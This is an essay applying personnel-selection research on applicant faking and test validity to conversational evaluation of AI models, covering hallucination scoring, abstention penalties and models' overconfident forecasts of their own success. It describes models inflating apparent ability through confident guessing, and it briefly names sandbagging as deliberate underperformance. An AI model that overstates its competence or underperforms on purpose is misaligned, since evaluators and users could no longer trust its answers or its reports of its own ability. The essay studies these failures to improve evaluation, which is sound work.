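# Detecting capability bluffing in conversational evaluations of AI models with methods from personnel selection research

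## What bluffing is and what hiring research measures

Capability bluffing means answering questions in a way that leads an evaluator to credit the answerer with ability or knowledge it lacks, whether or not the answerer intends this. The term is descriptive, not established. In a conversational evaluation, an evaluator asks an AI model questions and judges its ability by the answers. Employers do much the same when they interview job applicants, and they also risk rewarding applicants for sounding able. Personnel psychologists have studied for more than a century which ways of testing applicants predict good work. AI researchers have borrowed individual methods from them, but no one seems to have applied the research as a whole to AI evaluation.

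*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports a small example of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly said that the words did not rhyme.

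GPT-4o was not unusual. The researchers asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could also use it. Asked to produce an example under set constraints, the models failed about 40% of the time, ranging from 23% for the best model to 62% for the worst. They did no better overall at editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 for recognising examples, on a scale where 1 means random guessing, so the models misjudged a little over a quarter of them. These rates can't be assumed to hold for the systems of late 2026, but the test design is still useful because it compares a model's description of a skill with its attempt to use it.

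GPT-4o's explanation contained nothing false. An evaluator would go wrong only by inferring that a model that can explain a concept can also apply it, an inference that is usually safe with a human pupil. Mancoridis and colleagues explain why formally. Each concept has a set of relevant strings of text, such as everything that might be a haiku, and an interpretation, f, is any rule that sorts those strings into valid and invalid. One interpretation, f*, is correct. People hold only a few of the many possible wrong ones. For example, someone who believes that a haiku runs 5-8-5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore pick a short list of questions, called a keystone set, that a person will answer entirely correctly only if their f equals f*. The guarantee extends to models if they misunderstand things in the same ways as people. If a model can match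 f* on every keystone question and depart from it elsewhere, a good exam result is much weaker evidence of understanding than it would be for a person. The same doubt applies to any method borrowed from hiring, because psychologists validated those methods on people.

### Where inflated answers come from

Inflated answers have at least three sources. The first is *faking*, in which an applicant deliberately distorts answers to look better for a job. Faking is a form of *impression management*, which is psychologists' term for behaviour that shapes how others see one. Some impression management is honest, as when a candidate picks the best true example from a long career. The second source is sincere belief in an inflated account, which the psychologist Delroy Paulhus called *self-deceptive enhancement*. The third, in language models, is guessing, which training can reward because many scoring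 schemes give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. A model trained this way may produce a confident answer without any plan to mislead and without anything that could properly be called self-belief.

Psychologists' methods against faking mostly detect inflated claims without identifying the cause. Suppose an evaluator invents a plausible technical term and asks a model about it, and the model describes it at length. The answer shows that the model claims more knowledge than it has, but it would read the same whether the model was trying to impress the evaluator or training had simply favoured fluent replies to technical questions. The cause hardly matters to someone who needs a job done, but it affects which remedy will work. A warning may deter a deliberate faker but does not help a person who believes their own claims, and changing the scoring rule is the more obvious remedy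 for guessing. The opposite error is sandbagging, deliberate underperformance that makes a model look less able than it is.

### What a validity coefficient means

Psychologists evaluate a hiring method by comparing people's scores with their performance at work. A test is meant to measure a *construct*, an attribute such as conscientiousness or knowledge of accounting that nobody can observe directly, but employers want to predict the *criterion*, which here is later performance at work. The *validity coefficient* is the correlation between test scores and the criterion. At 0, the scores give no information about performance, and at 1 they would predict it perfectly. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) treats this predictive power as the property of a hiring method that matters most in practice.

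Most coefficients in hiring lie between 0 and 0.5. If an employer hires the 100 highest scorers from 200 applicants, a method with a coefficient of 0.2 will select about 56 people whose work would rank in the better half of all 200, and a method with 0.4 will select about 63. Random hiring would select about 50. For two applicants picked at random, the one with the higher score is the better worker about 56% of the time with a coefficient of 0.2 and 63% with 0.4. The formula for these percentages is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the coefficient and both scores and performance follow a normal distribution.

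Even so, the gains from testing add up over many hires. Schmidt and Hunter compute the average gain per hire by multiplying the coefficient, the spread of performance in the job, and the average test score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the applicant mean. For skilled work, they estimate that one standard deviation of output is 32% of the average. Hiring the top half of applicants then yields about 5% more output than hiring at random if the coefficient is 0.2, and about 10% more if it is 0.4. An evaluator of AI models often has only one candidate or a handful to judge, so an average gain is much less reassuring. At 0.4, the higher scorer of two candidates is still the worse performer more than a third of the time.

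The criterion also has weaknesses. In most studies it is a supervisor's rating, and two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at only about 0.5 to 0.6. Analysts allow for this by dividing the observed validity coefficient by the square root of that correlation, which raises the coefficient by 29% when the correlation is 0.60. This adjustment corrects for random disagreement but not for a supervisor's preference for smooth talkers, which would make a test of smooth talking look valid.

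### The old figures and the new ones

Schmidt and Hunter's list of validities for 19 hiring methods dominated the field for more than two decades. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the meta-analyses behind such figures, which pool the results of many studies, and mostly found lower values. The table gives both sets of figures for the main methods. The fourth column gives the value that the true coefficient should exceed in about nine settings out of ten.

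| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Low end (10th percentile) | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored by what has predicted performance | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
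| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 | |
| Assessment centre (a series of simulated work exercises) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | |

In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same job-related questions and rate the answers on fixed scales, which makes the answers comparable. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. In a work-sample test, the candidate performs a task taken from the job.

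Much of the difference between the two sets comes from a correction for *range restriction*. An employer can observe job performance only among the people it hired. If it hired the top scorers on a test, their scores lie close together, and the correlation between their scores and their performance understates how well the test would predict performance across all applicants. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how much more scores vary among applicants than among hires. Most studies do not report that, so earlier analysts took the average from the studies that did and applied it to all of them.

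Sackett and colleagues objected that studies with data on the spread of scores among applicants are not typical. Researchers can learn that spread only by testing applicants, as they do in a *predictive* study. Most studies are *concurrent*, meaning that researchers test current employees, whom the employer chose on other grounds. In the meta-analyses that Sackett and colleagues checked, between 74% and 98% of the studies were concurrent.

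The size of the correction depends heavily on whether the employer selected applicants on the test itself or on some other measure. If the employer takes the top half on the test, the standard deviation of the scores falls to 0.60 of what it was, and the correction raises the coefficient by about 67%. If the employer takes the top half on another measure, which has a correlation of r with the test, the standard deviation falls only to √(1 − r²(1 − 0.60²)) of what it was. With r at 0.5, about the highest correlation that Sackett and colleagues could find between different hiring methods, that is 0.92, and the correction is about 9%.

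In a European meta-analysis of ability tests, the average observed coefficient was 0.29. Correcting for range restriction and disagreement among supervisors raised it to 0.62. The range-restriction factor came from about a sixth of the studies, and over half of those had only inferred it from hiring rates, while 78% of all the studies had tested current employees. Sackett and colleagues kept only the correction for supervisor disagreement, which gave a coefficient of 0.40.

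This argument does not explain every drop in the table. Schmidt and Hunter note that their data allowed no range-restriction correction for work samples, so overcorrection cannot have produced the 0.54. That figure fell because Sackett and colleagues replaced an old review with a 2005 meta-analysis of 54 studies and 10,469 people, which found an observed coefficient of 0.26, or 0.33 after the adjustment for the criterion. The figure for unstructured interviews fell because they both dropped the range-restriction correction and added newer data. The old 0.38 came from nine studies with 531 people, which give 0.27 without the correction. A newer meta-analysis covering 2,594 people gives 0.18, and the average of the two, weighted by sample size, is 0.19.

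The revised figures move work samples from the top of the list to below structured interviews. They don't support the common belief that a work sample predicts better than a good interview, but they don't establish the reverse either, because the two averages come from different jobs and different people. Results for structured interviews also vary widely. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the middle 80% of the coefficients between 0.18 and 0.66, and suggest reading the estimate as "0.42, plus or minus 0.24". The case for work samples therefore has to rest on other grounds, chiefly that doing a task is harder to fake than describing one. The gap between structured and unstructured interviews is more relevant to conversational evaluation, because someone who judges a model by chatting freely with it is conducting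 an unstructured interview, which has a coefficient of 0.19 when used on people.

### Objections and later evidence

Several psychologists reject the revision. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the reasons for leaving concurrent studies uncorrected and describe conditions in which range restriction matters there too. Sackett and colleagues (2023) accept that restriction can be serious if the employer originally hired no more than one applicant in ten, using a measure that correlates above 0.70 with the new test, but they find it implausible that the average study met those conditions. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, a reply to the critics, they add that they favour a correction wherever the information for one exists. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion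 from Sackett's group, that meta-analyses using the customary correction had *under*estimated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25%.

The sharpest disagreement is about ability tests, especially the validity studies of the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery. Hunter's analysis of the older studies put the spread of scores among employees at only 0.67 of the spread among applicants. In *A reply to commentaries*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) cite newer studies from the same programme, where the figure is about 0.94. They also cite a re-analysis of the older studies, which gives 0.86 after their own adjustment. The 0.86 figure undermines Hunter's large correction, but it also implies some correction where the 2022 estimate had none. By a rough calculation, it would raise the coefficient for the older studies from 0.32 to about 0.37,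 still well below 0.51.

The reply by Sackett and colleagues also offers some direct evidence on the starting premise. It quotes a 1984 review in which the observed coefficient for ability tests was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the scores, and 0.26 where the employer used them to hire. Range restriction should produce that order, with the lowest coefficient where employers selected on the test itself.

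Newer data have further lowered the estimated correlation between cognitive ability and job performance. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and finds a correlation of 0.22 after corrections. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, find that range-restriction corrections are now minimal in about three-quarters of cases. They also find a steep decline in validities, which they attribute to education. As more jobs require a degree, applicants for any one job become more alike in ability. If they are right, part of the disagreement arises because the estimates come from two different labour markets. The debate continues, and Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, argue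 for keeping such tests in hiring and admissions.

The revisions for the other methods are small. The 2023 paper by Sackett and colleagues raises the estimate for assessment centres to 0.33, because ratings of managers, who are the usual candidates at these centres, are less reliable than the first calculation assumed. It also lists conscientiousness at 0.21.

Concurrent studies, which test current employees, make up 53 of the 54 work-sample studies and 74% of the studies in the newer interview meta-analysis. People who already have the job gain little by overstating their abilities to a researcher, and Sackett and colleagues list the incentive to fake among the differences between employees and applicants. The 0.42 for structured interviews therefore mostly describes how well these interviews work on people with little reason to bluff.

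## Scoring rules that reward confident guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that tests that give no credit for "I don't know" are a main reason language models still produce confident falsehoods, or hallucinations. They compare the models to students who bluff in written exams. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The argument covers two stages of model training.

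### Why training produces guesses

During pretraining, a model learns to imitate the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that it will make errors even if that text contains none. They start from an easier task, which is to look at a statement and classify it as valid or not. Half of the statements come from the training text and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can do this task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, set at one divided by the number of possible errors. In its simplest form, the result is

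err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_c is the share of statements it misclassifies, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, is the calibration error, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its fit just by rescaling its probabilities.

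Birthdays show how the formula works. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. No pattern in the text reveals a stranger's birthday, so for people missing from the training text, the classifier's error rate err_c is near one half, and nearly every date the model produces will be wrong. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that occur only once in the training text, a standard estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

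A finished product can avoid these errors. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make none, although it would imitate the training text poorly. Developers could teach a model to abstain in post-training, the later stage that turns it into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues think accuracy scoring discourages this. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while an abstention earns nothing. The guess can never score lower, so a model does best by guessing, even when p is 1 in 365. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

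The mathematics shows that the incentive exists, but not how much it has shaped actual models. Other parts of post-training can also inflate confidence. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, followed four families of small open models through their training stages. During training on examples of preferred answers, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy on multiple-choice questions grew by about 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Changing how benchmarks score abstentions might not remove that source of overconfidence.

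### When an answer is worth the risk

The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only if

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess.

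Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Model A answers every question and gets 60 right. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 35.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 55 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 25 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | −35 |

Model A outscores model B only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below one sixth of a point. A answers 35 more questions than B, which adds 5 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so the break-even penalty is 5/30. B is still not cautious enough when the penalty is high. It is right on 55 of the 65 questions it answers, or 85%, and at a penalty of 9 points it would have scored higher by abstaining throughout.

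OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting 0.05 points for each wrong answer would be enough to reverse the order.

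The size of the penalty for wrong answers also affects which model ranks first. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) rescores the SimpleQA results of eight models from 2024. At a penalty of 1, o1-preview comes first, with 42.7% right and 48.1% wrong. At a penalty of 2, it falls to fifth, and Claude 3 Sonnet comes first, with only 5.7% right but abstentions on three questions out of four. On questions this hard for the models tested, a net score mostly rewards abstaining. All eight models score below zero at both penalties, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

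Ideally, the penalty for an error would match the harm it does in use. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm varies by problem, application and user. They suggest stating the penalty and the threshold in each question's instructions, even if the numbers are somewhat arbitrary. (Their preprint pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Without a stated penalty, a model has to use one level of caution, which will suit only some penalties. With one, a single model can in principle do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues also want the rule in the main benchmarks, since a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence while many other benchmarks reward guessing.

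### Error penalties in human exams

Examiners have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE tests in the United States. A common version for multiple-choice questions with k options deducts 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer, or a quarter of a point when there are five options. The threshold for answering is then 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right, so blind guessing gains nothing on average. This penalty is much milder than one of 3 or 9 points, and a candidate with even a slight idea of the answer should still guess.

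An old objection is that the penalty also makes the exam a measure of willingness to take risks. Suppose two students can each rule out one of five options on 20 questions and know nothing else about them. With a penalty of 1/4 point for a wrong answer, guessing among the remaining four options earns 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/4), or 1/16 of a point, on average. A student who guesses on all 20 questions therefore scores an average of 1.25 points more than one who leaves them blank, although both know the same amount. Larger penalties can widen the gap. If both students are 80% sure of 20 answers and the penalty is 3 points, the one who answers scores an average of 4 points more.

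The objection also applies to language models, although "willingness to take risks" here means only how readily a model answers at a given level of confidence. Someone choosing a model for real work may want the score to reflect that, since a model that answers too readily will cause trouble, but someone who wants to know how much the model knows would not. Telling the model about the penalty, much as some employers warn applicants against faking, helps only if the model adjusts its answers in response.

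### Whether models follow a stated penalty

The *Nature* paper tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of 2025 and penalties (L) of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The prompt expressed the penalty as credit for abstaining. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives back 1, −L and 0, so the same decisions are best under both versions. At a penalty of 0, the prompt included an instruction never to abstain. Moon quotes the average scores per question for the two highest penalties.

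| Model | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |

The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. A negative score means that a model's accuracy on the questions it answered was below the required threshold. Gemini 3 Pro nearly broke even at a penalty of 3. At a penalty of 9, its score implies that it answered between 17% and 25% of all the questions incorrectly, even though each error cancelled nine correct answers.

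A model may answer when it should abstain because it misjudges its chance of being right, or because it judges that chance well but ignores the confidence threshold for answering. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tried to distinguish these two causes. They told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged up to 100 points, and asked how confident they were. The models abstained at almost the same rate as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was too low. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this improved the results of all ten models at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to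 just below zero.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The improvement supports this, but the models were also poorly calibrated on these questions. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, and its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 84 points. Even with the threshold enforced, all ten models scored below zero, so they would still have scored higher by abstaining every time.

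In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models an even starker choice. In one condition, a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 100, and the researchers prompted the models to give the answer with the highest expected reward. A model should then answer only if it is more than 99% sure. According to Moon's summary of this and related work, stating the penalties had only a partial effect on abstention. Training had a larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models for particular penalties, and at high penalties these models did better than an external threshold like the one Wang and colleagues applied.

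Moon's own experiments show how easily an evaluator could mistake the effect of a prompt's wording for caution. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and stated the threshold as the *Nature* paper did. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points.

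Many individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a stricter one, unless its estimate of being right has changed. One of the 12 versions did this on 40% of the questions, and the average was 13.5%. Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right and asked whether they would give it. On a scale where following the threshold exactly scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, they averaged 0.04. These models are far weaker than the four in the *Nature* experiment, which at least abstained more as the penalty rose. Even so, the results are a good reason to ask the same questions at several stated penalties and check whether the model withholds the right answers before treating a high abstention rate as good judgement.

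Applying the threshold outside the model avoids the inconsistency but requires a reliable estimate of confidence. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and kept the answer only if that probability passed the threshold. With a 50% threshold, this clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction. But when Moon derived the conversion from one set of trivia questions and applied it to a harder set with a 75% threshold, the models scored worse than if they had always abstained. An evaluator would therefore need calibration questions that closely resemble the test questions.

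### Knowing most and guessing often

One regularly updated benchmark reports knowledge and guessing separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models work without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but sets no numerical threshold. Another model sorts the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstentions (a). Jackson and colleagues then calculate three figures:

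- Accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a), which amounts to a penalty of 1
- Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, with abstentions and partial answers making up the rest. A model with high accuracy can therefore still have a high hallucination rate. In the first results, from November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, at 36%, but the best net score, 4.8, because it guessed less. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

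Scores have risen much higher since then. The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and drops questions that had become too easy. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led on both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

Fable's hallucination rate can be calculated from its other two figures. If it was right on 79% of the questions and its net score was 67, it was wrong on about 12%. It did not get 21% right, and 12 out of 21 is about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. The model with the most correct answers on the list thus gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it could not answer correctly. The two Gemini models did so on only 4% of such questions, but they also had fewer correct answers. Since their net scores were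 below Fable's, neither can have been right on more than about two-thirds of the questions.

A low hallucination rate is not evidence of knowledge. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and a program that refused every question would score 0%. A low rate also does not guarantee few wrong answers. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it answered about 22 of every 100 questions wrongly. Fable's rate on the harder edition was roughly twice Haiku's, but it gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions.

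Fable's 57% might not reflect poor judgement. Suppose it was certain of 51 answers in 100, about 70% sure of another 40, and abstained on the other 9. It would get about 28 of the 40 right and 12 wrong, which matches its published results. With a penalty of 1, answering all 40 would have been correct, because each had a better than even chance of being right. The same totals could come from a model that knew 79 answers, guessed wildly at 12 more and got them all wrong. To distinguish the two cases, an evaluator would have to ask the model for its confidence in each answer, or repeat the questions with a higher stated penalty and see which answers it withdraws.

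## What applicants and models say about themselves

Asking a model how confident it is helps only if its statements about itself are accurate. Employers have faced the same problem with personality questionnaires, which ask applicants how much they agree with statements like "I finish what I start" or "I stay calm under pressure." Employers usually can't check the answers, and applicants can often tell which ones look best.

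### How far applicants' scores rise

Most research on faking uses the *Big Five* personality traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). People can easily raise their scores when a researcher tells them to. According to the summary in *The “g” in Faking* (Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues, 2018), volunteers told to fake raise their scores on all five traits by similar amounts, whereas real job applicants raise conscientiousness and emotional stability most, the traits that best predict job performance. Applicants raise these two by a medium amount, conventionally about half a standard deviation. A 2006 meta-analysis by Birkeland and colleagues also found that applicants outscore employees especially on job-relevant scales.

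But applicants and employees are different people, so some of the difference between them may be real. Testing the same people twice avoids this problem. For *Testing personality in student selection*, Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025) gave a short questionnaire to people registering for teacher training in Austria, in a voluntary study that could not affect their applications. The 448 people in the final sample later answered the same questions in the admission exam. The table shows their average scores on a five-point scale.

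| Trait | Voluntary study | Admission exam | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 3.48 | 3.97 | 0.92 |
| Openness | 4.23 | 4.37 | 0.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.30 | 4.44 | 0.30 |
| Extraversion | 4.06 | 4.20 | 0.29 |
| Agreeableness | 4.07 | 4.18 | 0.19 |

These effect sizes are the average change divided by the spread of individual changes. Emotional stability rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation when measured against the ordinary spread of scores. It also had the most room to rise, since the other four averages were already above 4 out of 5. The study may understate faking, because people about to apply for a course may flatter themselves even in a voluntary questionnaire. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) pooled 20 studies that tested the same people under high and low stakes, and found moderately higher averages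 and slightly less spread under high stakes.

The number of applicants who fake is harder to estimate. Emotional stability scores rose by about half a point on average, which could mean that every applicant added half a point or that half of them added a whole point. Scores also change between sittings for reasons unrelated to faking, especially on scales with only four or five questions, so any count depends on how large a rise the researcher treats as faking.

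The number of applicants who fake also depends on how faking is defined. *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* (Tett and Simonet, 2021) describes four kinds. Some applicants state the opposite of what they believe about themselves, and others exaggerate. Some give whatever answer they expect the employer to like, without considering whether it is true. Others describe the reputation they hope to have at work. A strict definition that covers only the first group would give a lower count than a loose one that covers all four.

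### Whether faking does harm

Faking can do harm because some applicants do it more than others. If every applicant raised their score by the same amount, neither the ranking nor the validity coefficient would change. Tett and Simonet point out that people who are low on a desirable trait have the most room to exaggerate it, so the applicants who fake the most may be the ones an employer least wants to hire.

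Some psychologists think faking is harmless or even useful, because seeing what an employer wants and presenting oneself accordingly takes social skill, which most jobs reward. In one study that Tett and Simonet describe, people who faked more on a personality test later received better performance ratings from their supervisors. In another, Hogan and colleagues found that rejected applicants' scores hardly changed when they reapplied six months later, and concluded that people present themselves favourably all the time, so faking doesn't matter. But two later studies found sizeable increases in scores when applicants retook a test. Supervisors' ratings are also weak evidence, since supervisors may be rewarding the same social skill.

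Tett and Simonet's main objection is that a test can predict performance without measuring what it is supposed to measure. Geiger and colleagues' own experiment shows how this can happen. They asked 210 adults to fake two questionnaires for three jobs and scored how closely their answers matched the profile experts considered ideal for each job. People with more general knowledge did best, and reasoning and the ability to read emotions also helped. If such people also do better at work, a faked conscientiousness test will still predict performance, but partly because it has become a crude test of ability. An employer who also gives an ability test would then be measuring ability twice and would still lack a good measure of conscientiousness.

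Studies of how faking affects validity have produced conflicting results. Tett and Simonet list work by Ones and colleagues (1996) among the studies that found little or no effect, and Hough (1998) among those that found lower validity. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, a more recent meta-analysis by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, finds lower validity when the stakes are high. In unmatched studies, the average validity coefficient was 0.17 when the stakes were low, as when employees take a test for research, and 0.13 when they were high. In matched studies, the figures were 0.27 and 0.12. With a coefficient of 0.27, the higher scorer of two people is the better worker about 59% of the time, compared with about 54% for a coefficient of 0.12.

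Loy and colleagues attribute the drop to faking. Range restriction among the applicants could also contribute. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the validity figures for hiring methods in general, because most of those figures come from current employees.

Faking can also change who gets hired. Griffith and colleagues (2007) retested new employees six months after hiring them, and some who had scored high on conscientiousness as applicants now scored lower. Using the later, presumably more honest scores would have substantially changed the hiring decisions. Two other research teams report similar results. Faking can change who gets hired even if it barely changes the validity coefficient, because the coefficient describes all the applicants, while an employer with few places hires only from the top of the list, where inflated scores are concentrated. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim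 (2025) review the recent evidence in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* and conclude that faking lowers validity but that the tests still have useful predictive power.

### How well models predict their own success

A model's forecast of its own success is easier to check than an applicant's claim to be conscientious, because an evaluator can have the model attempt the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python coding tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They turned off extended reasoning so that a model could not work out the solution before giving its forecast.

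Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could still tell easier tasks from harder ones to some extent. The researchers paired each task a model solved with each task it failed, and calculated how often the model had given the solved task a higher probability of success. Random forecasts would score 50%, and most models scored higher. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the tasks apart, although the Claude models improved with each step up in general ability.

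In a second experiment, each model received offers of nine coding contracts, one after another, and decided whether to accept each one. It earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted or declined every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that judged its own ability perfectly would average 50 cents per contract offered. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in view, so a model could learn from its failures.

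Some models did learn from earlier contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had begun to decline the tasks it already rated itself less likely to complete, but it had not become better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as often and made almost no profit. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, although they had just seen themselves fail half the time.

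Barkan and colleagues found that the models' forecasts were too high, but that their choices were roughly rational given those forecasts. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that models often fail to act on their stated confidence. Different stakes may explain the discrepancy. Barkan and colleagues always set the gain equal to the loss, so the right threshold was 50%, while Wang and colleagues also used much larger penalties. A model that always used a threshold near 50% would seem to choose sensibly in the first experiment but take too many risks in the second when the penalties were large.

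The third experiment used 499 longer, multi-step software tasks, and ten OpenAI and Anthropic models gave a new forecast after each step. The forecasts mostly did not improve as the models learned more about the task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others.

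Two studies found similar overconfidence in newer models. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three leading models 100 difficult software repairs. A second copy of the same model then reviewed each repair and estimated the chance that it was correct. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three open models to forecast their success before they began command-line tasks, which involve typing commands into a computer. The predicted success rates for these tasks are the actual rates plus the gaps that Suvarna and colleagues report.

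| Model | Tasks | Predicted success | Actual success | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Software repairs | 73% | 35% | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repairs | 77% | 22% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repairs | 61% | 27% | 34 |
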